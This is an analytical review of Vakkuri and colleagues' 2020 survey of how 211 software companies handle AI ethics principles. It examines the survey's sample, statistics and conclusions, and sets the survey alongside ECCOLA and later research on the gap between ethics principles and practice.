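# The 2020 survey of AI ethics in industrial practice by Vakkuri and colleagues

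## What the survey measured and whom it asked

In 2020 Ville Vakkuri, Kai-Kristian Kemell, Joni Kultanen and Pekka Abrahamsson, of the University of Jyväskylä in Finland, published *The Current State of Industrial Practice in Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, a survey of how software companies handle the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). Based on answers from 249 people in 211 companies, they concluded that published guidelines on AI ethics did not appear to have had a notable effect on practice.

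The article appeared in the July–August 2020 issue of *IEEE Software*, a magazine published by the IEEE Computer Society. It is eight pages long and written for practitioners as well as researchers, which may explain why its description of the method is so brief.

### The guidelines of 2019

An AI ethics principle is a general value that AI systems or their makers should honour, such as transparency. AI ethics guidelines are published documents that set out such principles for developers, usually without legal force. Many existed by 2019. Vakkuri and colleagues regarded IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, whose first edition came out that year, as the most prominent. In April 2019 an expert group of the European Union presented its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, whose seven requirements include human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency and fairness (Nordic Council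 of Ministers, 2024). *AI Ethics in Industry* (Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson, 2019) also cites documents from Google, Intel and Microsoft and government reports from France, Germany and Finland.

Few people knew whether developers used AI ethics guidelines. IEEE had suggested in its own guidelines that practitioners had not widely adopted them. Earlier surveys had covered the text of the guidelines, the available tools, or public opinion, and Vakkuri and colleagues knew of none that covered what companies did in practice.

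The nearest evidence concerned an older and more general document, the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, gave 11 short scenarios to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Each participant played a new lead developer at a fictional company and chose between two actions or answered "unsure". About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The other half read that it rested on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any scenario, among either students or professionals.

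The experiment has limits. The control group had also just read that the company valued ethics, and in some scenarios nearly everyone made the same choice. Asked whether to copy code to a personal drive or stay late at the office, 27 of the 29 students with the code of ethics chose to stay, as did 32 of the 34 without it. With about fifty professionals in each group, the test could also have missed a small effect.

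The Jyväskylä team cited this result in *Implementing Ethics in AI* (Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson, 2019) as evidence that developers had not changed their ways of working at all. But McNamara and colleagues measured choices in imagined situations and did not observe anyone's work. In 2019 it was reasonable to suspect that guidelines had little effect on AI developers, and the survey was an attempt to check this.

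### From principles to questions

Vakkuri and colleagues based their questions to developers on a research framework they had built in late 2017. The framework used the computer scientist Virginia Dignum's ART principles of accountability, responsibility and transparency.

Transparency here means being able to understand how a system works, and who decided what during its development and why. Accountability concerns who is liable to whom, for what and why. Responsibility is a developer's own sense of obligation to act ethically, as distinct from liability imposed from outside. Dignum had defined responsibility as a chain linking a system's actions to all the decisions of the people involved. The team found that definition too hard to act on and took one from IEEE's guidelines instead.

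The survey adds predictability, meaning that the system does what people expect. Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, illustrated it with a coffee machine that brews eight times out of ten and leaves its owner wondering about the other two. They treated predictability as part of transparency, because people can more easily prevent or correct odd behaviour in a system they understand.

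The framework then breaks each principle into actions that a researcher can ask about. The team drew these from *Ethically Aligned Design*.

| Principle | Actions in the framework |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Tracing features; keeping the system predictable; tracing decisions to individual developers; having clear ways of making decisions |
| Accountability | Preparing for the unexpected; preparing for misuse and errors; handling errors; securing data |
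| Responsibility | Perceiving responsibility; distributing it; dealing with problems that arise; feeling concern about the software; treating data as sensitive |

On transparency, for example, an interviewer could ask whether the company could trace a development decision to the person who made it. One question about accountability was whether developers had prepared for someone misusing the system. On responsibility, the researchers wanted to know whether developers felt responsible at all, and whom they held responsible if the software did harm.

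Some of the actions fit their principles poorly. The team defined accountability as liability, but all four actions under it are engineering precautions, and a company could take all of them without knowing who would pay for any damage. The survey also included a direct question about liability, which partly fixed this problem. The framework lists tracing decisions to individuals under transparency, but the survey article discusses it under accountability. The answers are therefore better read question by question than as a score for each principle.

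The survey did not cover fairness, which the survey article describes as equality in AI systems, including the question of who benefits from them. The article gives no reason for the omission, but Vakkuri and colleagues had explained in earlier papers that when they built their framework in late 2017, the ART principles were the current topic and fairness was still emerging. In their first interview study, they added that they had excluded fairness because IEEE's guidelines did not include it. They later conceded that their model might leave out parts of the debate for this reason.

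The survey article opens with an Amazon recruitment system that learned from past hiring to prefer men, but the questionnaire left out fairness, so it could not show whether companies guarded against similar failures. *How Do Software Companies Deal with Artificial Intelligence Ethics?* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2022) later compared 39 companies with the EU guidelines, which do cover fairness, and found that the companies did not tackle it.

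### The interviews that came first

Before the survey the team put its questions to developers in two interview studies in Finland.

In the first part of their research, Vakkuri and colleagues interviewed six people at five companies that developed AI. Two of the companies had fewer than 25 employees. The others were a software company with more than 400, a vehicle company with more than 25,000 and a consultancy with more than 100,000. All six respondents agreed that taking ethics into account was useful for the organisation, but all six said their company's AI development practices did not do so.

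Despite that unanimous "no", the companies did attend to some of the matters that the guidelines cover, though they had no method that they thought of as ethics. Respondents at four of the five companies described ways of keeping track of who decided what, mostly documentation and audits. All six respondents described steps against unpredictable behaviour, and one company had removed functions from its system to make it more predictable. The chief technology officer of one small company tried to use the word "ethics" as little as possible, because everyone understood it differently.

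The researchers sorted the companies' answers into concerns and actions, using a model from Abrahamsson's earlier work on commitment in software companies. Under this model, a concern that leads to no action indicates a lack of commitment. For instance, all five companies wanted their developers to be able to understand the system, but only three had clearly acted on this. Vakkuri and colleagues warned that five companies could not represent the industry, and that American companies in particular might know more about the academic debate.

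The second study covered three healthcare projects, each building a prototype: a statistical tool for detecting social marginalisation, a speech-based tool for diagnostics and a tool for indoor navigation. From eight interviews Vakkuri and colleagues drew four conclusions:

- Developers and their teams did not discuss their own responsibility enough.
- Developers recognised transparency as a goal but did not formally pursue it.
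- They felt accountable for errors in program code and had the means to deal with them.
- They speculated about the wider social and ethical effects of their systems but had no means of addressing them.

The evidence on transparency is more mixed than the conclusion drawn from it. In the marginalisation project, transparency was a formal requirement, and the team understood the algorithms it used in depth. The other two projects had no such requirement, and their developers used third-party components largely without knowing how they worked inside. This suggests that requirements made a difference, but three projects are too few to establish it. Vakkuri and colleagues themselves called the sample small for far-reaching conclusions.

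### The questionnaire and the sample

The survey was meant to overcome that limit. Kultanen (2020), one of the survey's authors, wrote in the master's thesis *Current state of practice on AI ethics implementation in the industry* that the aim was to be able to generalise the results "through larger sampling". The team also wanted to find out how much better AI companies knew AI ethics than other software companies did, so it surveyed both.

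Of the 211 companies surveyed, 106 developed AI systems. The sample included 111 Finnish companies, 53 American companies, and 47 from 18 other countries. Almost half of the companies were not Finnish and almost half did not develop AI, so the common description of the sample as "Finnish AI firms" is wrong. From these totals alone, the number of Finnish companies that developed AI could be anywhere from 6 to 106. Vakkuri and colleagues pooled all the answers in their figures because the AI companies and the others had answered alike.

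The survey had 249 respondents from 211 companies, so at least 173 companies had only one respondent. Vakkuri and colleagues report some results as shares of respondents and others as shares of companies, and do not explain how they combined multiple answers from the same company.

Vakkuri and colleagues collected most of the answers face to face, in structured interviews, where the interviewer asks everyone the same set questions. The rest came through an online form. They recruited the American respondents through SurveyMonkey Audience, a paid service that finds people to fill in questionnaires. Comparing Finland with the United States therefore also means, to a large extent, comparing people who talked to a researcher with people who filled in a form. People may describe their company more favourably to an interviewer, and may take less care over a form. Vakkuri and colleagues do not mention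 screening out careless answers, whereas McNamara and colleagues, who recruited their professional respondents through a similar paid service, discarded anyone who gave nonsensical answers or finished in under a third of the typical time.

The questionnaire had demographic questions, such as the organisation's name and size; Likert questions, answered on a scale such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" or "not at all transparent" to "fully transparent"; and open-ended questions, which respondents answered in their own words. The article reports the Likert questions and draws on the open answers only in passing. Its text doesn't discuss any question about whether respondents had read or used guidelines, so its conclusion about guidelines is an inference from what they said about their work.

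*Ethics in AI*, de Lamare's 2022 master's thesis at Jyväskylä, reused the survey data and made some of the open questions public. One asked whether the organisation's policies considered accountability, responsibility, transparency or predictability, and if so how. Another asked what benefits the organisation had gained from considering them, which presupposes that it had gained some. De Lamare did not help collect the data and worked from a file of 140 companies, compared with the article's 211. AI played some part in software development at 60 of the 140, and only about 40 of those had answered the open questions. A third of these 40 had 500 or more employees.

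Vakkuri and colleagues report that most respondents had some say over the software they were describing. On a scale from "not at all" to "full authority", respondents rated how much they could affect the software's functions and the decisions made about it, and 68% answered between 4 and 7. If the scale began at 1, as seven-point scales usually do, 4 is the midpoint, so the 68% includes people who placed themselves in the middle. If answers were spread evenly over such a scale, 57% would fall in the same range. The figure therefore only weakly supports describing the respondents as largely people "capable of influencing the development in their companies".

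It is hard to say how far the results apply beyond these 249 people, because Vakkuri and colleagues give no response rate and do not explain how they selected the companies they approached. A random sample of this size would put a percentage within about six points of the true figure 95 times in 100, but nothing in the article indicates that the team selected at random. If companies interested in ethics were more willing to take part, a larger sample would not remove the bias. Vakkuri (2022), in a doctoral dissertation that includes the survey, counts it among five "qualitative" articles, a more modest label than Kultanen's aim of generalising. The survey can show that certain practices and gaps existed in a varied group of companies, most of them Finnish or American, but not how common they were in the software industry.

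The article also does not give the dates of the fieldwork. IEEE's online library held the accepted manuscript by 3 April 2020, so the team had finished collecting answers before then. The EU guidelines and the first edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* were barely a year old at that point, although IEEE had circulated drafts of the latter earlier. Respondents therefore had at most a year to use the finished documents, and some may have answered before the documents came out.

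## What the respondents answered and what follows from it

Vakkuri and colleagues said the answers showed "mixed maturity". About half of the companies had a plan for when their software misbehaved, but many respondents did not know who would be liable for harm, and few companies had considered transparency towards public authorities. Some of the survey's percentages are shares of people, others are shares of companies, and some leave out anyone who skipped the question.

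| Principle | Answer | Share | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Skipped the liability question or answered "I don't know" | 39% | All respondents |
| Accountability | Could trace decisions back to individuals | 43% | Companies |
| Responsibility | Felt personally responsible for harm caused by their software | 49% | Respondents who answered |
| Responsibility | Thought meeting mandatory standards was enough | 36% | Respondents who answered |
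| Transparency | Thought documenting to the regulatory minimum was enough | 43% | Respondents who answered |
| Transparency | Had little or no documentation | 26% | Not stated |
| Transparency | Did not know about transparency to public authorities | 19% | Not stated |
| Predictability | Had a fallback plan for irregularities | 48% | Companies |
| Predictability | Felt their system could not be misused | 51% | Companies |
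| Predictability | Had faced problems from unexpected behaviour | 34% | Companies |

### Accountability

Vakkuri and colleagues took the 39% as a sign that liability was an unfamiliar theme and therefore an overlooked one. But the figure combines people who skipped the question with people who said they did not know. On a question about personal responsibility, 16% of respondents gave no answer. If about as many skipped the liability question, only about 23% said "I don't know". A developer may also not know who is liable even when the company's lawyers have settled it in contracts, so the figure is better evidence of what developers knew than of what their companies had arranged.

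Of the companies surveyed, 43% reported that they could trace decisions to individuals. That figure may be too high, and Vakkuri and colleagues doubted it after reading many of these companies' open answers. Company size may partly explain the mismatch between the figure and the open answers. De Lamare, who reused the survey data, pointed out that tracing a decision should be easier in a small organisation, where fewer people could have made it. In a company of five, everyone may remember who decided what without keeping any record, but the company loses that knowledge when people leave.

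### Responsibility

Of the respondents who answered the question, 49% said they felt personally responsible for any harm their software caused. Because 16% skipped the question, that is about 41% of everyone surveyed, or roughly 100 of the 249 people. If everyone who skipped it also felt responsible, the share would be 57%, so the survey doesn't show whether most respondents felt responsible.

Many respondents did not know who was ultimately responsible. They may still have felt personally responsible, because a developer can feel obliged to prevent harm without knowing who would be held responsible for it.

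Vakkuri and colleagues also asked whether responsibility lay with the developer or the user. Of those who answered, 36% thought it was enough to meet mandatory regulatory standards and that users had to look after their own safety beyond that. The team concluded that respondents "outsourced responsibility to the users" despite having a say over the software. On its own, a 36% minority does not support such a general statement.

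### Transparency

Respondents considered transparency important. They mostly took it to mean that the development team, and to some extent the user, understands the data and algorithms. They paid less attention to the transparency of the development process.

Of those who answered about documentation, 43% thought it enough to document what regulations require, and another 26% reported scarce documentation or none. If these were alternative answers to one question, the remaining 31% or so may have documented more than the minimum. Vakkuri and colleagues saw some conflict between this limited documentation and the importance companies attached to transparency.

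The regulatory minimum varies by industry, so the 43% probably covers very different practices. A medical device maker that documents only what the law requires may keep thorough records, while a games studio with the same policy may keep almost none.

### Predictability

By far the largest group of respondents felt that their systems were predictable, yet 34% of companies had faced problems because a system behaved unexpectedly. Vakkuri and colleagues called this a possible contradiction, but a company could give both answers if its system worked as expected for years and then failed once.

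Almost half of the companies (48%) had a fallback plan for irregularities. Many other respondents said that they had none for unexpected behaviour, or did not know whether they had one. The article does not report whether the companies that had already had trouble were the ones with a plan, which would suggest that they learned from failures.

Slightly more than half of the companies (51%) felt that their system could not be misused. Some may have been right, since an internal tool with a handful of users offers few opportunities for misuse. But a company that rules out misuse has no reason to prepare for it, and it can suffer even when someone else is responsible. In one scandal that the team cited as background to the survey, the consultancy Cambridge Analytica used Facebook users' data for political advertising without their consent, and Facebook suffered bad publicity although it had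 not misused the data itself.

### Companies with and without AI

AI companies and other software companies gave similar answers, so Vakkuri and colleagues concluded that companies treated AI as "just another feature" when it came to ethics. They also concluded, mostly from the same comparison, that the implementation of AI ethics was still at an early stage.

The article reports no significance test, and it pools the two groups in its figures, so readers cannot run one themselves. They can work out how large a difference the survey could have missed. Suppose that the team had drawn both groups at random and that about half of each gave a certain answer. With 106 companies in one group and 105 in the other, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is

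1.96 × √(0.25/106 + 0.25/105) ≈ 0.135,

or 13.5 percentage points. For example, 54% of AI companies and 42% of the others might have had a fallback plan. The overall figure would still be 48%, as reported, and the gap of 12 points would be within the margin. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference, a survey of this size would need that difference to be about 19 points. The team did not report drawing its sample at random, so the true uncertainty is larger.

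The groups may also have been less distinct than their names suggest. One passage in the article describes the AI companies as developing AI systems, and another as "developing or deploying" them, which could include companies that only used a system they had bought. De Lamare identified the AI companies in the data by a still broader question from the questionnaire, whether AI was "somehow involved" in the company's software development. Six of the companies that said yes used AI for analysis, and three used it to speed up operations or improve products and services. If the article sorted companies by the same question, its AI group included some that built no AI for others. Such mixing would make the groups' answers look more alike.

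The survey asked about documentation, liability and fallback plans, which matter for any software. It had no graded question where a company could report that it checked its training data for bias. AI companies may have given the same answers as everyone else because they treated AI as an ordinary feature, or because the questions were about ordinary software practices.

As further support, Vakkuri and colleagues stated that AI projects share 90% of their activities with other software projects. They attributed this to *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by D. Sculley and colleagues at Google. The paper only weakly supports the claim. Sculley and colleagues estimated that machine learning code may make up at most 5% of a mature system, but this is a share of the code, not of the work. Much of the remaining code connects the machine learning components to everything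 else. They mainly argued that machine learning systems have all the maintenance problems of ordinary software, plus others of their own.

Even if 90% of the work were the same, the ethical problems could lie in the other 10%. Neither good documentation nor a fallback plan would by itself have kept Amazon's recruitment system from favoring men.

### Finland and the United States

Vakkuri and colleagues found no notable differences between Finnish and American companies. The main exception was that the Finnish companies operated in more regulated industries and seemed to put more emphasis on following industry rules. With 111 companies in one group and 53 in the other, the margin of error for a difference between their percentages is about 16 percentage points, assuming random samples.

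The larger difficulty is that the Americans filled in a form while most other respondents talked to an interviewer, so a difference in how people answered could have hidden a difference in what their companies did. If American companies documented their decisions more carefully, but Finnish respondents described their habits more favorably because they were talking to a researcher, the answers would look alike although the practices differed. The form, rather than the interview, may also have produced the more favorable answers.

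The team could have checked this by comparing interviews with online answers from the same country. It interviewed people only when schedules allowed, so some Finnish respondents may well have answered online, but the article does not separate the answers by method.

### Whether the guidelines had an effect

The survey's best-known conclusion is that the various AI ethics guidelines did not appear to have had "a notable impact on practice". The graded answers appear in two figures, one on the developer, liability and responsibility, and the other on unexpected operation and transparency. Neither figure covers the use of guidelines, although Vakkuri and colleagues say that their article covers the graded questions in full.

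Measuring the effect of guidelines requires comparing practice before and after their publication, or developers who had used them with developers who had not. McNamara and colleagues could make a comparison in their earlier experiment because they showed the ACM code of ethics to only half of their participants. The Jyväskylä team surveyed companies once and did not report which of them knew the guidelines, so its percentages do not show whether practice had improved. For example, the 48% of companies with a fallback plan would be a marked improvement if the share had been 20% in 2017, but a decline if it had been 60%.

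The comparison between AI companies and others comes closest to testing whether guidelines written for AI changed practice. If they had changed it a great deal, AI companies should have been ahead of the rest, and they apparently were not. This is some evidence for the team's conclusion, but given the margins of error, it is only evidence against a large effect.

The guidelines had also had little time to change practice, although some companies had started earlier. *Artificial Intelligence: The Global Landscape of Ethics Guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) lists guidelines that Tieto, a Finnish IT company, issued for itself in October 2018. Still, a company has to read a guideline, decide what it means for its products and change its routines before a survey can detect any effect. Low adoption in 2019 or early 2020 would therefore be weak evidence of what guidelines could achieve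 in five years.

Kultanen, whose thesis combines the survey with interviews, went further than the article. The thesis reports that developers were not aware of the academic discussion of AI ethics and considered the subject important only in principle, and that professionals used no tools or methods to put it into practice. If so, this would explain why guidelines had no effect, since people cannot apply guidelines they do not know about. But Kultanen also concluded that companies did not implement AI ethics principles, which is hard to reconcile with the 48% that had a fallback plan and the 43% that reported traceable decisions. These companies were doing some of what the principles require, even if they did not think of it as ethics.

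The survey therefore better supports a narrower conclusion, that there was a gap between what AI ethics guidelines recommended and what developers did (a principles-to-practice gap). It does not show whether the gap would have been wider without the guidelines.

### What the open answers add

The gap may have been wider than the percentages suggest. Vakkuri and colleagues report that, judging by the open answers, the companies dealt with these issues less well than their graded answers indicated. This is plausible, because agreeing that one's company is transparent is easier than describing how. The shares reporting good practice, such as the 43% with traceable decisions, are therefore probably upper limits. However, the article gives no quotations or counts from the open answers, so readers cannot check this claim.

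De Lamare later analysed the answers that 40 companies using AI gave to 20 of the open questions. De Lamare marked recurring themes and then looked for patterns, mainly by sorting the companies by size.

One question was whether considering accountability, responsibility, transparency "and/or" predictability showed in practice in the company's development processes. Of the 40 companies, 29 (73%) answered "yes" and 7 answered "no". The "yes" answers made up 81% of the clear answers.

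The question was easy to say yes to, so this result contradicts the team's doubts less than it first appears to. A company could truthfully say yes if it worked on predictability and ignored the other three principles. The sample also favoured companies with something to report, since about a third of the AI companies in de Lamare's file had left all the open questions blank. De Lamare concluded cautiously that companies recognised that ethics existed and was necessary, but that it had not yet taken a main role in AI development.

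Four of the seven "no" answers came from companies with fewer than ten people, although such companies made up only 17% of the sample. De Lamare suggested that small companies divide their work less clearly. The thesis treats these answers as evidence that small companies are less transparent, but the question covered four principles at once, so a "no" is not specific to transparency. The thesis also attributes the seven "no" answers to this question in one place and, in another, to a question about whether the organisation's policies considered the principles. With so few companies, the pattern is at most a lead for further research.

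Eight companies mentioned trust, customer loyalty or a better image as benefits they had gained from considering the principles, five mentioned better software and three mentioned saving money. One respondent warned that neglecting the principles could cause communication problems and a weaker sense of ownership, which could lead people to ignore regulations.

Companies also chose which of the four principles were relevant to discuss at the time and which would be in the future. They chose accountability least often in both cases. De Lamare wondered whether they were unwilling to accept responsibility or thought accountability was too obvious to need discussion. This result fits the high share of respondents who had no answer about liability, but both results come from the same survey, so one does not confirm the other.

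### The comparison with the EU requirements

In June 2022 Vakkuri and colleagues presented a study of how far 39 companies that worked with AI met the seven requirements in the EU's guidelines. They again found a notable gap between guidelines and practice. It was widest for societal and environmental well-being and for diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. They described both requirements as new to software development, and the companies tackled neither.

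This may explain the 2020 survey's mixed results. Companies may have done better where a principle overlapped with what software engineers or regulators already demanded, such as handling errors and keeping records, and worse where it required something unfamiliar. The five companies in the team's first interviews had likewise taken steps against unpredictable behaviour without thinking of them as ethics.

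The comparison should not count as independent confirmation of the survey unless its 39 companies turn out to be different ones. Its abstract does not identify the source of the data. Three of its six authors had also written the survey article, and the number of companies is close to the 40 AI companies whose open answers de Lamare analysed in the same year. The data may therefore have a common origin, though this is not proven.

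## The authors' remedies and the debate on principles and practice

Vakkuri and colleagues ended their article by advising companies to concentrate on a few key practices instead of relying only on values and principles. Guidelines such as *Ethically Aligned Design* could be a starting point, but a company would first have to make them practical for its developers, project teams, product owners and customers.

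### The article's advice

The main proposal was to treat ethics as a non-functional requirement, which is a quality the software must have, such as security or speed, rather than a function it performs. Many software teams work in sprints, which usually last a few weeks, and take their tasks from a list called the backlog. They often write these tasks as user stories, short statements of what someone needs from the software.

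Vakkuri and colleagues wanted the product owner, who manages the backlog, to make sure it contained ethical user stories. For a recruitment system, one such story might be that a rejected applicant can find out which information counted against them. Developers can build and test that, unlike an instruction to "be transparent".

The team also warned against three mistakes:

- Handing ethics over to someone else, such as a high-level ethics committee.
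- Leaving ethics to developers without a method, so that they have to rely on their own abilities.
- Appointing one person to implement ethics, when the whole development team should take part.

Vakkuri and colleagues also gave business reasons. An ethical problem is much cheaper to deal with during design than after release, and privacy could become a selling point. Better documentation would also help a company communicate with the public and regulators.

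Only part of this advice rests on the survey. The call for better documentation has the most support, since 26% reported little or none. The article gives no results on ethics committees, appointed individuals or user stories, so its data cannot show whether companies that avoided the three mistakes did better. The team's earlier interviews partly support the warning about developers without a method, since the developers interviewed had no means of addressing the wider effects of their systems. The article gives no cost figures to support its claim that acting on AI ethics "will quickly pay back".

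The advice is also in tension with the team's diagnosis. Vakkuri and colleagues took it as a sign of immaturity that companies treated AI as just another feature, yet they advised companies to manage its ethics with the ordinary tools of software projects. That can work if the ordinary process identifies the problems specific to AI. For example, developers can add a task to the backlog to test a recruitment system for bias only if someone thinks of it.

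### How ECCOLA works

The group was already working on a method to prompt such thoughts. Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2021), in *ECCOLA*, presented it as a deck of 21 cards that a company can add to whatever development method it uses. The deck has eight themes:

| Theme | Cards |
|---|---|
| Analyze | 1 |
| Transparency | 6 |
| Safety and security | 3 |
| Fairness | 2 |
| Data | 2 |
| Agency and oversight | 2 |
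| Wellbeing | 2 |
| Accountability | 3 |

The cards draw mainly on the IEEE and EU guidelines, and they cover fairness, which the survey left out. Each card explains why an issue matters, what to do about it and how it might come up in practice. The team works out its own answers to the questions on the cards, and half of each card is blank for notes.

Card 7, on privacy and data, can serve as an example. Suppose a team is building an app to monitor the spread of COVID-19, a task that the researchers set in one of their workshops, and the next sprint will add a way of recording contacts between people. The team would go through three steps:

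1. **Prepare.** The team picks card 7 and any other relevant cards, and notes why it left the rest out.
2. **Review.** The developers keep the card at hand as they work. They discuss whether the app needs to know where people are or only which phones have been close to each other. They choose the second option and write the decision and their reasons on the card.
3. **Evaluate.** At the end of the sprint they check that they did what they had planned, for instance that the app stores no locations. Then they choose cards for the next sprint.

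Another team might instead decide to store locations and record that decision. It would also have used ECCOLA correctly, because the method requires a team to consider the question and record its answer, whatever it is.

### How the group evaluated ECCOLA

The researchers began in 2018 by testing RESOLVEDD, a decision procedure from business ethics, on five student teams. Students who had to use it discussed ethics and left a written record of their decisions, but they found the procedure detached from the rest of their work. Their commitment faded quickly once it was no longer compulsory. The researchers concluded that AI needed its own ethics method. The result could also mean that developers will drop any ethics method unless they are required to use it.

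Twenty-seven student teams used three successive versions of ECCOLA in early 2019 while working on ideas for autonomous shipping. The researchers collected the cards and scored the notes on them from 0 for a blank card to 2 for full sentences. Fewer teams used the cards that described AI ethics principles (53%) than used the other cards (75% on average). Cards on accountability were among the least used. This fits the survey, in which many respondents could not answer the question about liability.

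Students also found the early versions too academic and too rigid, so the researchers simplified the language and let teams choose their cards. These changes made ECCOLA easier to use, but they also let teams skip whatever they find difficult. Vakkuri and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know whether users made informed decisions about which cards to leave out.

Later tests involved a blockchain project, workshops with researchers and, by 2021, three companies with a total of 11 users. The companies reported that ECCOLA worked alongside their existing methods. The research team had not yet formally interviewed the companies or collected any of their cards.

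Based on this, Vakkuri and colleagues claimed that ECCOLA makes its users aware of ethical issues and produces a record of their decisions, though the record is almost guaranteed because writing notes is part of the method. They did not claim that ECCOLA leads to ethical AI systems, and they pointed out that nobody had a way to measure that.

The tests had no control groups and mostly lacked data from before people started using the cards. Vakkuri and colleagues therefore wrote that their data could not show that ECCOLA increased ethical consideration compared with using no tool. In the next paragraph, they argued that ECCOLA did increase it, based on their RESOLVEDD study and their earlier research on companies, from which they concluded that developers largely ignored ethics when they had no tool.

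In effect, their earlier research served as the control group. The survey is unsuited to that role because it covered different people and nearly half of its companies had a fallback plan, which also makes "largely ignored" too strong. A better test would give ECCOLA to some teams and not to others, then compare how well each group met the same guidelines. Vakkuri and colleagues suggested using guidelines such as the EU's as the standard in future studies.

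### Why principles might fail

ECCOLA assumes that developers mainly lack a practical method. Other researchers have looked for the cause elsewhere.

In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt compared AI development with medicine. Doctors apply ethical principles within a profession that has shared aims, long-established norms and legal accountability. AI developers have much less of this, so agreement on principles may not change what they do. Vakkuri and colleagues cited Mittelstadt (under the misprinted name "M. Brent") for the suspicion that guidelines had little effect.

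The survey added companies' answers to a debate that had been mostly conceptual. The companies were uncertain about liability, as one would expect if accountability were weak. But the article reports nothing about professional norms, so the survey does not test Mittelstadt's explanation. If he is right, a deck of cards can provide only part of what companies need to put AI ethics into practice.

Jessica Morley, Luciano Floridi and colleagues reviewed the available tools in *From What to How* (2019). Most dealt with the technical side of AI, such as machine learning. The tools were unevenly spread across ethical principles, and some were immature. The survey article cites this review to show that tools covered only small parts of development and that no method yet covered a whole project. The survey added information about the people who might use the tools, whom the review did not cover.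 Ruster (2025), in *Responsible AI Practices*, still found a mismatch between the narrow focus of technical approaches and the systemic barriers to responsible AI.

Morley's group later recognised that their review had assumed developers knew about ethical problems and wanted to solve them. To check this, Morley, Kinsey and colleagues collected 54 survey responses and interviewed six people in the UK for *Operationalising AI ethics* (2021). Of the respondents, 91% thought it very important to design AI products ethically. Only 13% had used ethical design specifications, while 28% said they would find them useful. The corresponding gap for codes of conduct was much smaller. One interviewee wanted to do the right thing but said, "we just don't know what that is or how to do it".

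Their recommendations resemble those of the Jyväskylä team. They wanted ethics reviews to become as routine as code reviews, with questions built into the software that developers use to manage their projects. Their interviews also support the warning against leaving ethics to one person. Interviewees said that people who felt responsible but lacked senior managers' backing risked retaliation and burnout. A whole team could face the same risks, though, and the survey article has little advice for senior managers. Morley and colleagues called their work a pilot study because the sample was small.

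Daniel Schiff and colleagues included incentives among several explanations of the gap between principles and practice in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020). According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they saw an organisation as a collection of groups with different incentives, some of which may conflict with responsible use of AI. They also warned that a company might take up AI ethics to improve its standing with customers. They proposed impact assessment, a structured examination of a system's likely effects, with those involved taking part.

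The survey does not show whether methods or incentives matter more. Over a third of those who answered thought it enough to meet mandatory standards, but this may be because they saw no benefit in doing more or because they did not know what more to do. Two other results suggest that incentives matter more. Students stopped using RESOLVEDD when they no longer had to, and Morley and colleagues found that practitioners struggled to justify the extra cost of ethical design without a clear return. If incentives are the main problem, companies are unlikely to keep using ECCOLA unless customers, managers or the law give them a reason to.

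### How others have cited the survey

A citation to "Vakkuri et al., 2020" may not refer to the survey. The ECCOLA article uses that label for three works: the survey, an earlier paper on ECCOLA, and *"This Is Just a Prototype"*, a study of startup-like software projects. In 2021, Morley and colleagues cited "Vakkuri et al. 2020" for the statement that the best way to implement AI ethics remains unknown. Their reference list shows that they meant the prototype study. The list does not include the survey, although the survey bore directly on their question about what developers know and do.

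The group's account of the survey became more negative. In 2020 Vakkuri and colleagues reported "mixed maturity". In the later ECCOLA article they wrote that practitioners were not actively tackling the principles, and used this finding to argue that developers needed a practical method.

Some of the survey article's advice also seems to have been cited as a finding. The ECCOLA article states that companies cannot outsource ethics or implement it by hiring an expert, and cites "Vakkuri et al., 2020". The wording suggests that this is the survey article, which makes the same points as recommendations, without data.

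The IEEE Computer Society published a milder summary in May 2022. Its staff described the results as "mixed" and wrote that companies had some awareness of the need for standardised AI ethics but required more. They left out the conclusion that guidelines had had no notable impact, as well as the ethical user stories and the three mistakes. They also recommended training and educating staff, which the article had not recommended. Someone reading only the summary could conclude that companies mainly needed to learn more about ethics, whereas Vakkuri and colleagues had stressed systematic methods.

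### Is "gap" the right description?

More recent critics have questioned the idea of a gap between principles and practice. In *The Gaps that Never Were*, Ruster and Davis (2025) argued that the metaphor had misled the field, leading researchers to produce many toolkits, guidelines and frameworks to bridge the gap without solving the problem. They said the metaphor implies that principles and practices are separate, that work proceeds in a straight line from one to the other, and that both stay fixed.

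They compared this picture with fieldwork at three startups that had AI in their portfolios. At these startups, principles and practices were intertwined, the work was not linear, and values changed with time and circumstances. The sample was small, and all three startups were actively working on their principles, so companies that pay no attention to ethics may be quite different.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, offered another explanation. They interviewed 14 people who worked on AI systems against human trafficking, in fields such as law enforcement, business, research and support for survivors. Earlier studies had mostly covered technology companies, where commercial pressure could explain why ethics received lower priority. Do-Ngoc and Carmel wanted to know why practice still varied among people with a strong ethical purpose.

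Their interviewees had different ideas of what that purpose required. One worked on a chatbot for people who might be victims of exploitation, and assumed that an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder. The chatbot therefore needed no account, did not collect IP addresses and had a quick-exit button. Another interviewee, who investigated trafficking using data from the dark web, saw protecting data regardless of the consequences as a hindrance.

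Do-Ngoc and Carmel described four points at which an ethical concern can get lost:

- **Perception.** People do not recognise the concern. One interviewee had almost nothing to say when asked about racial profiling.
- **Judgement.** People recognise it but give priority to something else, such as revenue.
- **Action.** People consider it important but lack the money or authority to act, or they regard it as someone else's responsibility.
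- **Materialisation.** People act on it, but the result never reaches users, covers only part of the concern or does not last. Some tools fell out of use after staff left.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel also argued that choices that look technical can be ethical. One team was developing a screening tool for workers at risk of exploitation. Frontline staff wanted it to store photographs so they could tell apart workers with similar names, but the developers decided that photographs would put the workers in too much danger. Do-Ngoc and Carmel relied on what people told them. They did not observe the work itself or interview survivors or workers.

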